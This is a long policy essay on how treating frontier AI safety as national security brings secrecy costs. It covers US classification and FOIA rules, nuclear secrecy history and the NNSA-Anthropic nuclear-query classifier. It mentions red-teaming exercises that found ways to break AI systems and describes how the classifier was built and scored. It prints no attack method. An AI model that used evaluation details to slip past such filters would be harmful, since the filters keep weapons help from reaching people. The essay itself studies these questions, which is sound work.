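# Secrecy and classification costs of treating frontier AI safety as national security

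## How national-security secrecy works, and what it could cost AI safety

National-security secrecy is the set of rules and habits a state uses to restrict who can see information about defence, intelligence and foreign relations. Its core is classified information, which the state has formally marked as secret and which only people with a clearance and a need to know may see. For most of its history the system covered war plans, codes, spies and weapons. It has recently begun to cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because governments fear that such models could help people break into computer networks or build weapons. Defence and intelligence agencies now help test these models, and they bring their usual secrecy rules with them.

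Research on AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control, developed more openly than national-security work. Researchers at companies, universities and nonprofits published much of what they found and criticized each other's methods in public. How much of this openness is lost when the work comes under security restrictions depends on how those restrictions work, and the American ones vary more than the word "classified" suggests.

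### Who may classify, and what

President Franklin Roosevelt issued the first American executive order on classification in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, and presidents have written most of the rules since. Barack Obama signed the current order on 29 December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives unit that oversees the system, publishes the text as *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009).

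Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have "original classification authority", which comes from the president directly or through written delegation. The US government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and infrastructure vulnerabilities. The official must also have reason to expect that a leak would damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The classification level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

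For AI the second condition matters most. A company's private research on its own model lies outside the order unless the government commissioned or controls it, while the results of an agency's test of the same model lie within reach. (Restricted Data, the category for nuclear weapons information, works differently: it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it.)

A security clearance, which an agency grants after a background investigation, makes a person eligible to see classified information up to a set level. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information. An outside scientist therefore needs a sponsor in government or at a contractor, and officials must then agree that the scientist's work requires the document.

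The order also limits what officials may classify. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, spare anyone embarrassment or restrain competition, and they may not classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. They also must not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, but this rule creates no right that a court could review. Only "authorized holders", people who already have lawful access to the information, may formally challenge its classification as improper. An interagency panel hears their appeals, and it received one that year, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The appeal came from inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the defence intelligence agency that breaks codes and protects government communications. The panel upheld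 the classification but told the NSA to mark more precisely which portions were classified.

Only 1,661 officials had the authority to classify information in the first place in fiscal 2024. Most markings come from what the order calls derivative classification, in which anyone with a clearance who copies or summarises classified material must carry its marking forward. Classification expires by default ten years after the original decision, but officials can extend this to 25. Ten years is a long time in AI. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had not yet been published in late 2016.

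### Closure without classification

A good deal of the information kept from the public is unclassified. Some of it is protected by contracts such as nondisclosure agreements. The government's agreements still bind employees after they leave. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's book earnings because he had skipped pre-publication review, in which an agency reads a text before publication and can ask the author to change it or not to publish. The government did not argue that the book contained classified information. Outside testers are bound by similar agreements with AI companies, which can waive them at any time.

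Export controls restrict who may receive a technology. An American firm may need a licence to send controlled software or technical data abroad, or to show it to a foreign colleague in the United States, which the rules also treat as an export. Published information is largely exempt, so the rules most affect what a company keeps private, such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

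Agencies also have a label, Controlled Unclassified Information, for material that is not secret but that some law, regulation or government-wide policy obliges them to safeguard. In July 2026 the Defense Department used it to block a report on the F-35 fighter by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, as Responsible Statecraft reported in *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*

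An agency can also withhold research without classifying it. In October 2024 about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking leading AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in an exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways to break the systems. The institute did not release the study, reportedly because of political pressure (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). In one respect this leaves outsiders worse off than classification would, because no official has to sign for the decision, describe the damage disclosure would do or set an expiry date.

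Their main remedy is the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone may ask a federal agency for its records, and if the agency refuses, a federal court can order it to produce them, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* sets out. Nine exemptions limit the right. DOI OIG's *FOIA Exemptions and Exclusions*, a guide from the Interior Department's inspector general, explains them in plain words, and four matter for AI testing:

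- Exemption 1 covers classified information.
- Exemption 3 covers whatever another federal law forbids agencies to disclose.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which describes much of what an AI company hands to a government tester.
- Exemption 5 covers privileged internal communications, including drafts that precede a decision, and so can shelter an unfinished evaluation.

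The others concern internal personnel rules, personal privacy, law enforcement, bank supervision and data about wells. Three narrower exclusions protect certain criminal investigations, informants and FBI intelligence records.

Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act covers only records that are "in fact properly classified", according to the statutory text reproduced in TTB's *Nine Exemptions*. A judge can therefore review whether a record was properly classified, but judges mostly defer to the agency's sworn account of the danger of releasing it. If the existence of a record is itself classified, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has one. The Act also does not apply to private businesses, Congress or the federal courts, as the requesters' guide *What is a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request?* notes, so it does not cover a test that an AI company runs in its own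 offices if the results stay there.

### Why some people who fear AI disasters want defence allies

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of how a subject comes under rules like these in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They called the process securitisation. Someone with standing, such as a minister or a general, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, usually the state, and argues that the threat justifies steps outside ordinary politics. This is a "securitising move", and it becomes securitisation only if the audience accepts it. Exceptional measures and a smaller circle of decision-makers then seem justified. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. Buzan and his colleagues regarded securitisation as, in most cases, a failure of normal politics, and wanted issues returned to open debate where possible.

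Advocates of AI safety have made such moves themselves. In May 2023, several hundred researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who believe the statement have practical reasons to seek help from defence ministries.

The best reason to treat AI safety as national security is that defence and intelligence agencies have secret knowledge of threats. Only people who know how nuclear devices work can judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build one, and nearly all of them hold clearances. The agencies also have expertise in counterintelligence. A company's security staff can hardly be expert in how foreign services recruit insiders, and anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Defence agencies own secure computing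 facilities where they can run dangerous models, and they have far more money than civilian regulators. Defense News reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) that the Defense Department proposed a budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027. Defence agencies also have influence with legislators who distrust regulation but listen to generals.

A legislature could give a civilian agency the money and the computers, but could not easily give it the weapons knowledge.

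### Possible costs, and the case for secrecy

Critics of the alliance tend to combine several complaints that are better considered separately, because each needs different evidence and some may be true while others are false.

- Errors go uncaught. Fewer people check a closed test, so mistakes in its design or interpretation should survive longer. If so, outsiders who later gain access ought to find faults that insiders missed.
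- Findings do not reach other developers. A flaw in one company's model may well exist in a rival's, whose engineers lack clearances. The evidence here is who learned of a flaw, and how late.
- Companies and citizens cannot contest the rules. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of June 2026, the level of hacking ability that brings a model under government testing is itself classified. The claim fails if people outside the agency can get a threshold or a ruling changed.
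- Allies and foreign scientists drop out. The United States normally clears only its own citizens, while AI research draws on people from everywhere. Attendance lists and co-authorships before and after a closure would show the effect.
- Agencies gain power without answering for it. What counts is whether legislators, judges or inspectors see enough to correct a bad decision, and whether they ever have.

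Openness also has risks. A published list of 139 ways to break AI systems helps developers fix flaws, but it also helps attackers until the developers have fixed every one, and nobody knows how to fix some of them. Publishing a test of whether a model can help make a weapon is worse, because a set of hard questions with graded answers is close to a manual. Even if only the result is published, thieves can learn which weights are worth stealing when it shows that one model is far better than its rivals at breaking into networks.

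Published tests also lose their value because developers can train a model on the questions, either deliberately or by accident when the questions turn up in text collected from the web. This raises the score without changing the danger. An intelligence service would also contribute nothing if it could not protect its sources, so the realistic alternative to a closed test may be one that doesn't draw on what the service knows.

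These arguments for secrecy are strong for test questions still in use, unrepaired flaws and sources, but weaker for a test's general method, its pass mark or the name of the body that ran it. Not all of them call for classification, since a tester can keep its questions confidential without any executive order.

### The record on over-classification

Past practice is partial evidence of whether officials would limit secrecy to the items that need it. In March 1997 a commission that Congress had created to study government secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reported that agencies had made nearly 400,000 Top Secret designations in 1995, about 22,000 of them original and the rest derivative. The commission unanimously described secrecy as a form of regulation and argued that the government would guard its important secrets better if it kept fewer. Obama signed the Reducing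 Over-Classification Act in October 2010 (Congressional Research Service, *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*), but it does not seem to have solved much of the problem. In 2018 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) told the president that the classification system was unsustainable and that excessive classification impeded the sharing of information needed against security threats, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2018).

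The most recent figures are from fiscal 2024, when ISOO examined nine classification guides, the manuals that tell staff what to mark, from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. It found deficiencies in eight. At one agency, the employees interviewed did not know their guide existed. Inspectors also read 161 classified documents and found errors in 34% of them. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the 34% figure is evidence of sloppiness and does not measure how often agencies over-classify.

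Appeals are more relevant. A member of the public who asks an agency to declassify a document and is refused can appeal to the same interagency panel. In fiscal 2024 the panel decided appeals over 33 documents. It released 20 in full and 6 in part, and kept 7 closed, so it overruled the agency at least partly on 26 of them. People appeal over documents they have reason to think can be released, often old ones, so this proportion is weak evidence of how the panel would treat a new test report. The delay may be more informative. The panel decided 14 appeals and closed another 44 on administrative grounds, while about 1,200 were waiting. At that pace it would need some twenty years to clear the queue, even if nobody filed another appeal.

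The Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, also found declassification slow. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), it complained that a 7,000-word summary of intelligence from before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and 17 interview transcripts, remained classified against the stated wishes of the 9/11 Commission, which had produced them. ISOO and the board both exist partly to promote disclosure, so they can be expected to find too little of it, but their evidence that classification markings outlast the reasons for them is hard to dismiss. Nobody appears to have measured how often officials wrongly classify new technical findings.

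### Harmless facts in combination

Another argument for secrecy is that harmless pieces of information can reveal a secret when combined. For example, a staff list, a delivery schedule and a road map may each be harmless but together reveal a hidden site. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory, and the Supreme Court accepted a version of it in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items, but only if the combination reveals something that the individual items do not and that meets the ordinary tests for classification. AI strengthens the argument, because a language model can read and cross-reference in hours what would once have taken a team of analysts months.

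On 30 July 2026, the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals that included rifles jamming in soldiers' hands in Vietnam, to check independently whether weapons work before mass production. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*. Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check. The Pentagon justified the restriction to Responsible Statecraft by saying that adversaries could use AI to turn scattered unclassified data points "into highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

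The worry has some basis, because the reports describe the weaknesses of weapons, many of them still in service. But removing the reports was an odd remedy. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found the files still at their old web addresses on 17 August and copied them. Any competent foreign intelligence service had already had years to do the same, so the removal mainly hindered journalists, voters and congressional staff. POGO also pointed to one statute that requires an annual report without dissemination controls and another that requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (2026), Democrats on the armed services committees, stressed in a letter of 12 August that all the reports were unclassified, and demanded their return.

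Warren and Norcross suspected a motive other than security, and the timing gives them some support. A reorganisation in May 2025 had cut the office's authorised civilian staff from 126 to 30, and GAO auditors warned in June 2026 that weapons might reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". This does not prove that the official reason was a pretext. But the department put the reports behind a login, so no named official had to describe the damage or set an end date, as the compilation clause would have required.

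The reasoning also has no natural limit. It would apply to AI incident reports, safety evaluations and the documentation that companies publish with their models, and to more of them as AI improves. Anyone who defends withholding such information on these grounds should at least be able to tell a cleared judge or legislator, if not the public, what the combination reveals that the separate pieces do not, and which adversary does not already have the pieces.

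### Five questions for every case

Nuclear laboratories, export orders and reviews of cryptography papers have little in common on the surface. The same five questions make them comparable.

1. What did the authorities close? It may be a whole field, a test's questions, its results or only its pass mark.
2. By what instrument? Classification, contract, export licence, a clause in a statute and plain silence bind different people and end in different ways.
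3. Who lost sight of it? Outside scrutiny, meaning checks by people who are neither the developer nor the agency in charge, can come from academics, journalists, courts, legislators or independent testers, and a closure rarely shuts out all of them.
4. What did the defence side contribute? Knowledge that nobody else had weighs more here than money or prestige.
5. Did that contribution need the closure? An agency may have had to hide its sources in order to help at all, or it may have closed the results out of habit when the same help could have come with the findings in public.

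## Nuclear secrecy and nuclear safety, 1946 to today

Congress passed a secrecy law specifically for nuclear weapons information in 1946, which began the longest record of a dangerous technology being managed in secret. Some advocates of AI safety now see that law as a precedent for AI research, so it matters how eighty years of secrecy affected the safety of bombs and reactors.

### Information that is born secret

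The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved nuclear weapons from the army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and created the category of Restricted Data. The category now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Information stays in the category until the government removes it.

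Information can be Restricted Data without any official deciding that it is. A physicist who works out a bomb design at home, with no clearance and no government papers, has produced Restricted Data. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, a column in a legal newspaper, explained that under this theory the government need not show that anyone had classified or leaked the information, only that it fits the definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the statute requires. For a publisher, that means having reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage.

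Congress loosened the system in 1954 because it wanted a private nuclear power industry. According to *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of AI regulation (Mark and Scher, 2025), the new Act let the AEC share Restricted Data with companies and declassify information whose release posed no "undue risk", an easier standard than before. It also added weapon design to the definition of Restricted Data.

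For decades officials enforced the law mostly by persuasion. In 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to hold back an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed. Nobody tested the born-secret rule in court until 1979.

### The Progressive case

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to look into secrecy in weapons production. Morland had no clearance and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He spent six months reading public sources and, with official permission, touring weapons plants and interviewing employees, and worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb. Morland (2005) described himself as an abolitionist on practical as well as moral grounds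 and thought citizens needed the information to form opinions about the weapons.

The dates come from Judge Robert Warren's findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). On 27 February 1979 the Department of Energy, which had taken over the AEC's weapons work, received the article with a request to check its accuracy. Officials replied within days that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused on 7 March, the government sued on 8 March, and Warren issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March. On 26 March he offered mediation by a panel with clearances, which would include two weapons scientists and two media representatives. The two sides did not agree, and he issued a preliminary injunction. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

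Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by providing "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He did not regard it as a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. Bethe, now a witness for the government, swore that the design concepts did not appear in the public literature. Warren reasoned that a wrong ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, which later courts could repair, while a wrong ruling against the government might lead to thermonuclear war. This reasoning allows a sufficiently terrible outcome to outweigh any right, however unlikely the outcome is, and Warren did not estimate how likely war was.

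Secrecy also limited who could examine the evidence. Warren took testimony only as written affidavits, without cross-examination, and read the most important ones in private. Morland and the editors refused clearances because they would have had to sign secrecy agreements, so their lawyers could not tell them what the sealed papers contained. On 3 April Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, sent Bethe documents that he thought bore directly on the case. Four derived from disclosures that the Soviet physicist L. I. Rudakov had made in 1976. Morland (2002), who published the correspondence, noted that the covering letter stayed classified until May 2001. The public therefore could not weigh an argument that the Soviet side had already revealed part of the secret.

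The rest came out while the injunction was in force. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, but Warren ruled that it did not count as public because officials had declassified it by mistake. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to complain that the government's affidavits had confirmed Morland's design was broadly right, which readers could not otherwise have known, and the department classified their letter. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected nuclear information as a hobby, sent another senator a letter with a diagram and a list of key components, and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September.

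The government dropped the lawsuit the next day. A Justice Department spokesman said that Hansen had exposed the three "critical concepts" it was trying to protect, according to the wire report in The Daily Collegian, *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979). He said other countries would now find it easier to build the weapon, but called the lawsuit moot. Morland's article appeared that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

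Because the government withdrew, no appeals court decided whether Congress may make a private person's ideas secret, or whether facts scattered through public sources become secret again when someone assembles them. Warren's ruling does not bind other courts, and the born-secret rule remains in force. Little evidence so far supports his prediction of "direct, immediate and irreparable damage". India announced a thermonuclear test in 1998, though many specialists doubt the claim, and North Korea announced one in 2017. No public evidence connects either programme with the article.

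### Faults that outsiders learned of late

The case concerned how a bomb is meant to work. Officials also withheld information about how bombs and reactors might fail, sometimes without classifying it.

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the AEC what would happen if a large power reactor lost its coolant and both its emergency cooling and its containment failed. The published study, WASH-740, gave a worst case of 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an update. Because reactors had grown, the new estimates were worse, at about 45,000 deaths and 100,000 injuries, according to Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

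*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes what happened to the update. Wellock is the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. The AEC hired a contractor to calculate the probability of a major accident, hoping that a low figure would put the casualty figures in context. The contractor estimated at most one major accident in 500 years of reactor operation, which would still allow two a year in a country with 1,000 reactors. A second method gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor per year. The regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the AEC published none of it.

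The update was unclassified, but the AEC did not publish it and refused to give it to antinuclear groups or to Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska. The AEC released it in 1973, about eight years late, after Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue. Its motive for withholding the update was plainly institutional, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. One of its chairmen, Dixy Lee Ray, later called the original WASH-740 an "albatross around our necks".

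Under outside pressure, the AEC had promised Gravel a new study, and in 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability of accidents as well as their consequences. Officials expected the study to be reassuring, but Rasmussen's draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, nearly sixty times the one in a million that regulators had in mind. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and faults that disabled several systems at once, but regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks. The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 followed the pattern Rasmussen had described.

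People might therefore have learned what made reactors dangerous several years earlier if the update had not been withheld, although the methods of 1965 might not have been good enough to find out. Even after Rasmussen's study was published, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made serious use of its findings only after the Three Mile Island accident. Critics had found real flaws in his calculations, and the commission had partly disowned the study two months before the accident.

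The accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, was public knowledge, but classification hid its details. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in flight and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013). One bomb's parachute opened and its firing sequence began. In a 1962 book, the physicist Ralph Lapp wrote that five of that bomb's six safety devices had failed, but readers could not check his claim.

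Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, could check Lapp's account, and he wrote a classified comment on it in 1969. Jones found that two of the bomb's four safety devices did not work in the air and a third failed during the fall, which left a single low-voltage switch. He concluded that this type of bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role", in which armed bombers were kept constantly in the air. Bateman reports in *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* that the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the document through the Freedom of Information Act. *The Guardian* published it in September 2013, 52 years after the accident.

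Jones was one official writing eight years after the event, but a declassified Sandia report supports the same conclusion. Burr (2014) presented the report in *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident*, written for the National Security Archive, a research group that collects government records. According to the report, the crash had moved one bomb's switch to "armed" by the time the bomb hit the ground, and the bomb could have exploded if the shock had not also damaged the switch contacts.

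Engineers inside the system thus understood the problem, but the voters and most of the legislators living with the risk did not. The air force ended airborne alert flights in 1968, after bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain and Greenland. Publishing the Goldsboro findings might have ended the flights sooner, though nobody can show this.

The weapons laboratories had better safety devices by the 1970s, but the armed services were slow to install them. Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, warned the Atomic Energy Commission in November 1974 that it should refit or retire the older bombs that aircraft carried. A 1986 Sandia study still found that the United States could not claim "in an absolute sense" to take every action to ensure the safety of combat-ready weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014).

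Outsiders learned of the problem in May 1990, when *The Washington Post* reported that the army had been secretly repairing nuclear artillery shells in Europe that might go off by accident. The House Armed Services Committee then relied on a panel of three physicists with clearances: Sidney Drell of Stanford University, John Foster, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, and Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate. The panel completed its report in December and issued an unclassified version. It wrote that new computer models showed a greater risk of unintended nuclear detonation for some warheads than experts had believed. Only about half of the stockpile had modern electrical safety, and about a quarter had explosives that resist detonating in a crash or fire. The panel was particularly worried about a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert, and about the W88 warhead on the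 Trident II submarine missile, which sits close to the missile's propellant.

The Pentagon had already taken the short-range missile off alert in June 1990, but the navy kept the W88, which is still in service. The panel shows that cleared outsiders can find faults and tell the public about them without revealing a design. However, the panel came about sixteen years after Fowler's warning and followed a press report.

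### What the secret system contributed

People inside the system worried about safety despite the secrecy. In 1950 an AEC committee of experts was alarmed that the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, might run out of control more violently than anyone had thought. It suggested that proof that the odds of such an accident were one in a million would settle its concerns. In 1968 the Pentagon adopted a similar standard for weapons. The chance of an accidental nuclear explosion had to be below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in a crash or fire.

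Sandia's engineers met the standard with two components. A "strong link" blocks electricity from the detonators until it receives a particular pattern of signals, which stray current in a crash is very unlikely to reproduce. A "weak link" is a part without which the weapon cannot detonate, and it is designed to fail early in a fire, before the strong link can give way. The laboratories also developed coded locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone without the code from arming a weapon. Engineers could hardly have made these large contributions without detailed knowledge of the bombs.

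It is less clear that the principles had to stay secret once the engineers had found them. Bell Labs devised fault trees, diagrams that trace how small failures combine into large ones, for the American missile programme in 1962. The method spread to civilian reactors and became a basis of Rasmussen's study. Secrecy could also keep safety devices from people who needed them. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons after 2001 but had not shared the locks known as permissive action links. Sharing them might have revealed something about American weapons, and a treaty obligation not to assist other countries' weapons programmes also stood in the way.

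The best argument for secrecy is that it slowed the spread of the bomb. In 1940, at Leo Szilard's urging, physicists in America withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement badly, ruled graphite out and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. But the physicists in America withheld their result voluntarily, before any secrecy law existed. Spies weakened the legal secrecy that followed. The Soviet Union based its first bomb, tested in 1949, on an American design that Klaus Fuchs and others had passed on.

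An experiment at Livermore between 1964 and 1967 suggests that basic design was never the main obstacle to building a bomb. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design in under three years. They did not have to obtain plutonium, which takes reactors, chemical plants and a great deal of money. Mark and Scher note that nine states have nuclear weapons today and no terrorist group is known to have one, and they suggest that secrecy may be part of the reason. But inspections, alliances and controls on materials operated over the same period, so the number of nuclear states does not show how much secrecy contributed.

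### A precedent for classifying AI research

Mark and Scher ask whether the government could treat AI research as it treats nuclear research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Both think classifying research is sound policy, so the obstacles they find are ones that even supporters of the policy recognize.

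The first is the constitutional protection of speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic AI research, and probably company research too, though perhaps less strongly. Marking a paper secret does not by itself prevent its publication. The government can ask a court for a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech in advance, but courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. The test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a classified history of the Vietnam War. It allows a prior restraint only if publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

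Warren could cite the known destructive power of a hydrogen bomb. In September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration of AI causing destruction, and no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative risk, even one of extinction. They advise legislators to avoid blanket bans on research and restrict only findings that would meet the test.

They are more optimistic about controls on finished models. Engineers write and discuss training algorithms, which makes them look like speech, but nobody communicates ideas by reading out a model's weights. Even if courts treated models as speech, they could uphold a licence requirement for releasing one, as long as the standards were clear, decisions came promptly, developers could go to court and the government had to justify a refusal.

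Administrative law is the other obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to settle questions of major economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer. According to Mark and Scher, no existing law gives an agency the power to classify private AI research. President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act for some AI reporting rules in 2023, but that law exists to secure supplies and would be a weak basis for restricting information, so Congress would have to pass a new statute.

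Making rules under that statute would also be slow. The White House budget office can take 90 days to review a draft, the public then has 30 to 60 days or longer to comment, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI scheme from both the review and the public comments. That would save most of a year but remove the main opportunity for companies, scientists and citizens to object to a badly written rule. The definition of what is secret matters most in a born-secret system, because no official decides about each document and there may be no decision to appeal.

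### How far the analogy holds

Secret AI knowledge would be hard to define. Nuclear weapon design is a narrow subject with one customer, and people who study it rarely have another use in mind. Yet the definition of secret nuclear knowledge also covered power generation, and Congress had to relax the rules within eight years so that an industry could exist. AI methods are far more general. A technique that makes training a model cheaper is as useful for a translation service as for a system that breaks into networks, so a rule that classified methods to prevent dangerous uses would also classify much of computer science.

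AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns the knowledge. The government built the bomb in its own laboratories, with staff it had already cleared, and for years it was the only employer in the field. Private firms hold most of the advanced knowledge about AI and employ many foreigners who could not easily get clearances. A born-secret law might make it a crime for some of those employees to keep discussing their own work. It would also apply to university researchers, who mostly find flaws in AI systems with the same methods developers use to improve them.

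Mark and Scher recognise that AI has no equivalent of plutonium. Advanced chips are scarce, but people can do useful AI research on ordinary computers, and Mark and Scher expect the hardware barrier to fall as methods improve. They conclude that monitoring would be extremely difficult without a robust classification scheme. If materials do not hold a dangerous actor back, secrecy about methods matters more, but it is also harder to maintain because many more people can rediscover withheld methods. Hansen did this with the hydrogen bomb as a hobby, even though he could not test his answer, and AI researchers often can test theirs.

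The comparison works better for a few specific things that are easy to identify and that their owners already keep private, such as the weights of a dangerous model or the details of an unrepaired flaw. If a language model composed a correct and still secret nuclear weapon design, the born-secret rule would seem to apply directly to the text, and the company's staff would be holding a nuclear secret without the clearance to read it.

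## Nuclear-weapons experts testing AI models, 2024 to 2026

A company that wants to stop its chatbot from helping people build nuclear weapons cannot easily check whether it has succeeded. Its staff cannot judge an answer about weapon design unless they know which facts are correct and still secret, and officials may not tell anyone who lacks a clearance. Officials also cannot mark the answers right or wrong, because the marks would reveal the secrets, as the government's affidavits accidentally did in the *Progressive* case.

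The born-secret rule for Restricted Data could apply to a correct weapon design that a model composed. *AI “Born Secret”?*, an analysis from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, suggests that if a developer can prevent a model from communicating nuclear secrets, perhaps only the model's outputs would be born secret, and not the model itself. This would help companies that run models on their own servers and can filter the outputs, but not developers who publish their model weights, because filters are very hard to enforce on a model that anyone can download.

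### Turning secret knowledge into a filter

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took the problem to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear stockpile. In April 2024 NNSA specialists began "red-teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, or attacking it to find its faults, in a top-secret computing environment. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such a setting. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made the work public that November. By then the pilot was testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had unveiled in June. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, though it said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

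After a year of these tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic said in August 2025 that the agency had written the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to use it. This suggests the list is unclassified, but Anthropic has not published it.

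The two sides then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into dangerous and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. They worked in a cycle:

1. Anthropic's staff turned the indicators into a classifier that could check conversations as they happened.
2. Starting from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, the company generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some concerning and some benign.
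3. It ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked whether the labels were right.
4. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

Using artificial prompts meant that Anthropic did not have to give its users' conversations to a government agency or see the agency's classified material. Anthropic received the experts' knowledge only as a list of warning signs and verdicts on the artificial prompts. Anthropic thought arranging this exchange had been harder than the technical work.

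Without the NNSA's help, a company could have built a nuclear filter by blocking obvious words or asking retired physicists, but it could not have known whether the filter was blocking the right things. No outside scientist without a clearance could have replaced that help.

### What the test figures mean

The published test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and labeled the other 5.2% benign, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). It raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall.

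The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, which amounted to 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. A set of 300 would then contain roughly 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and 81 harmless ones. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 81 harmless prompts could still have an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 4%, at 95% confidence.

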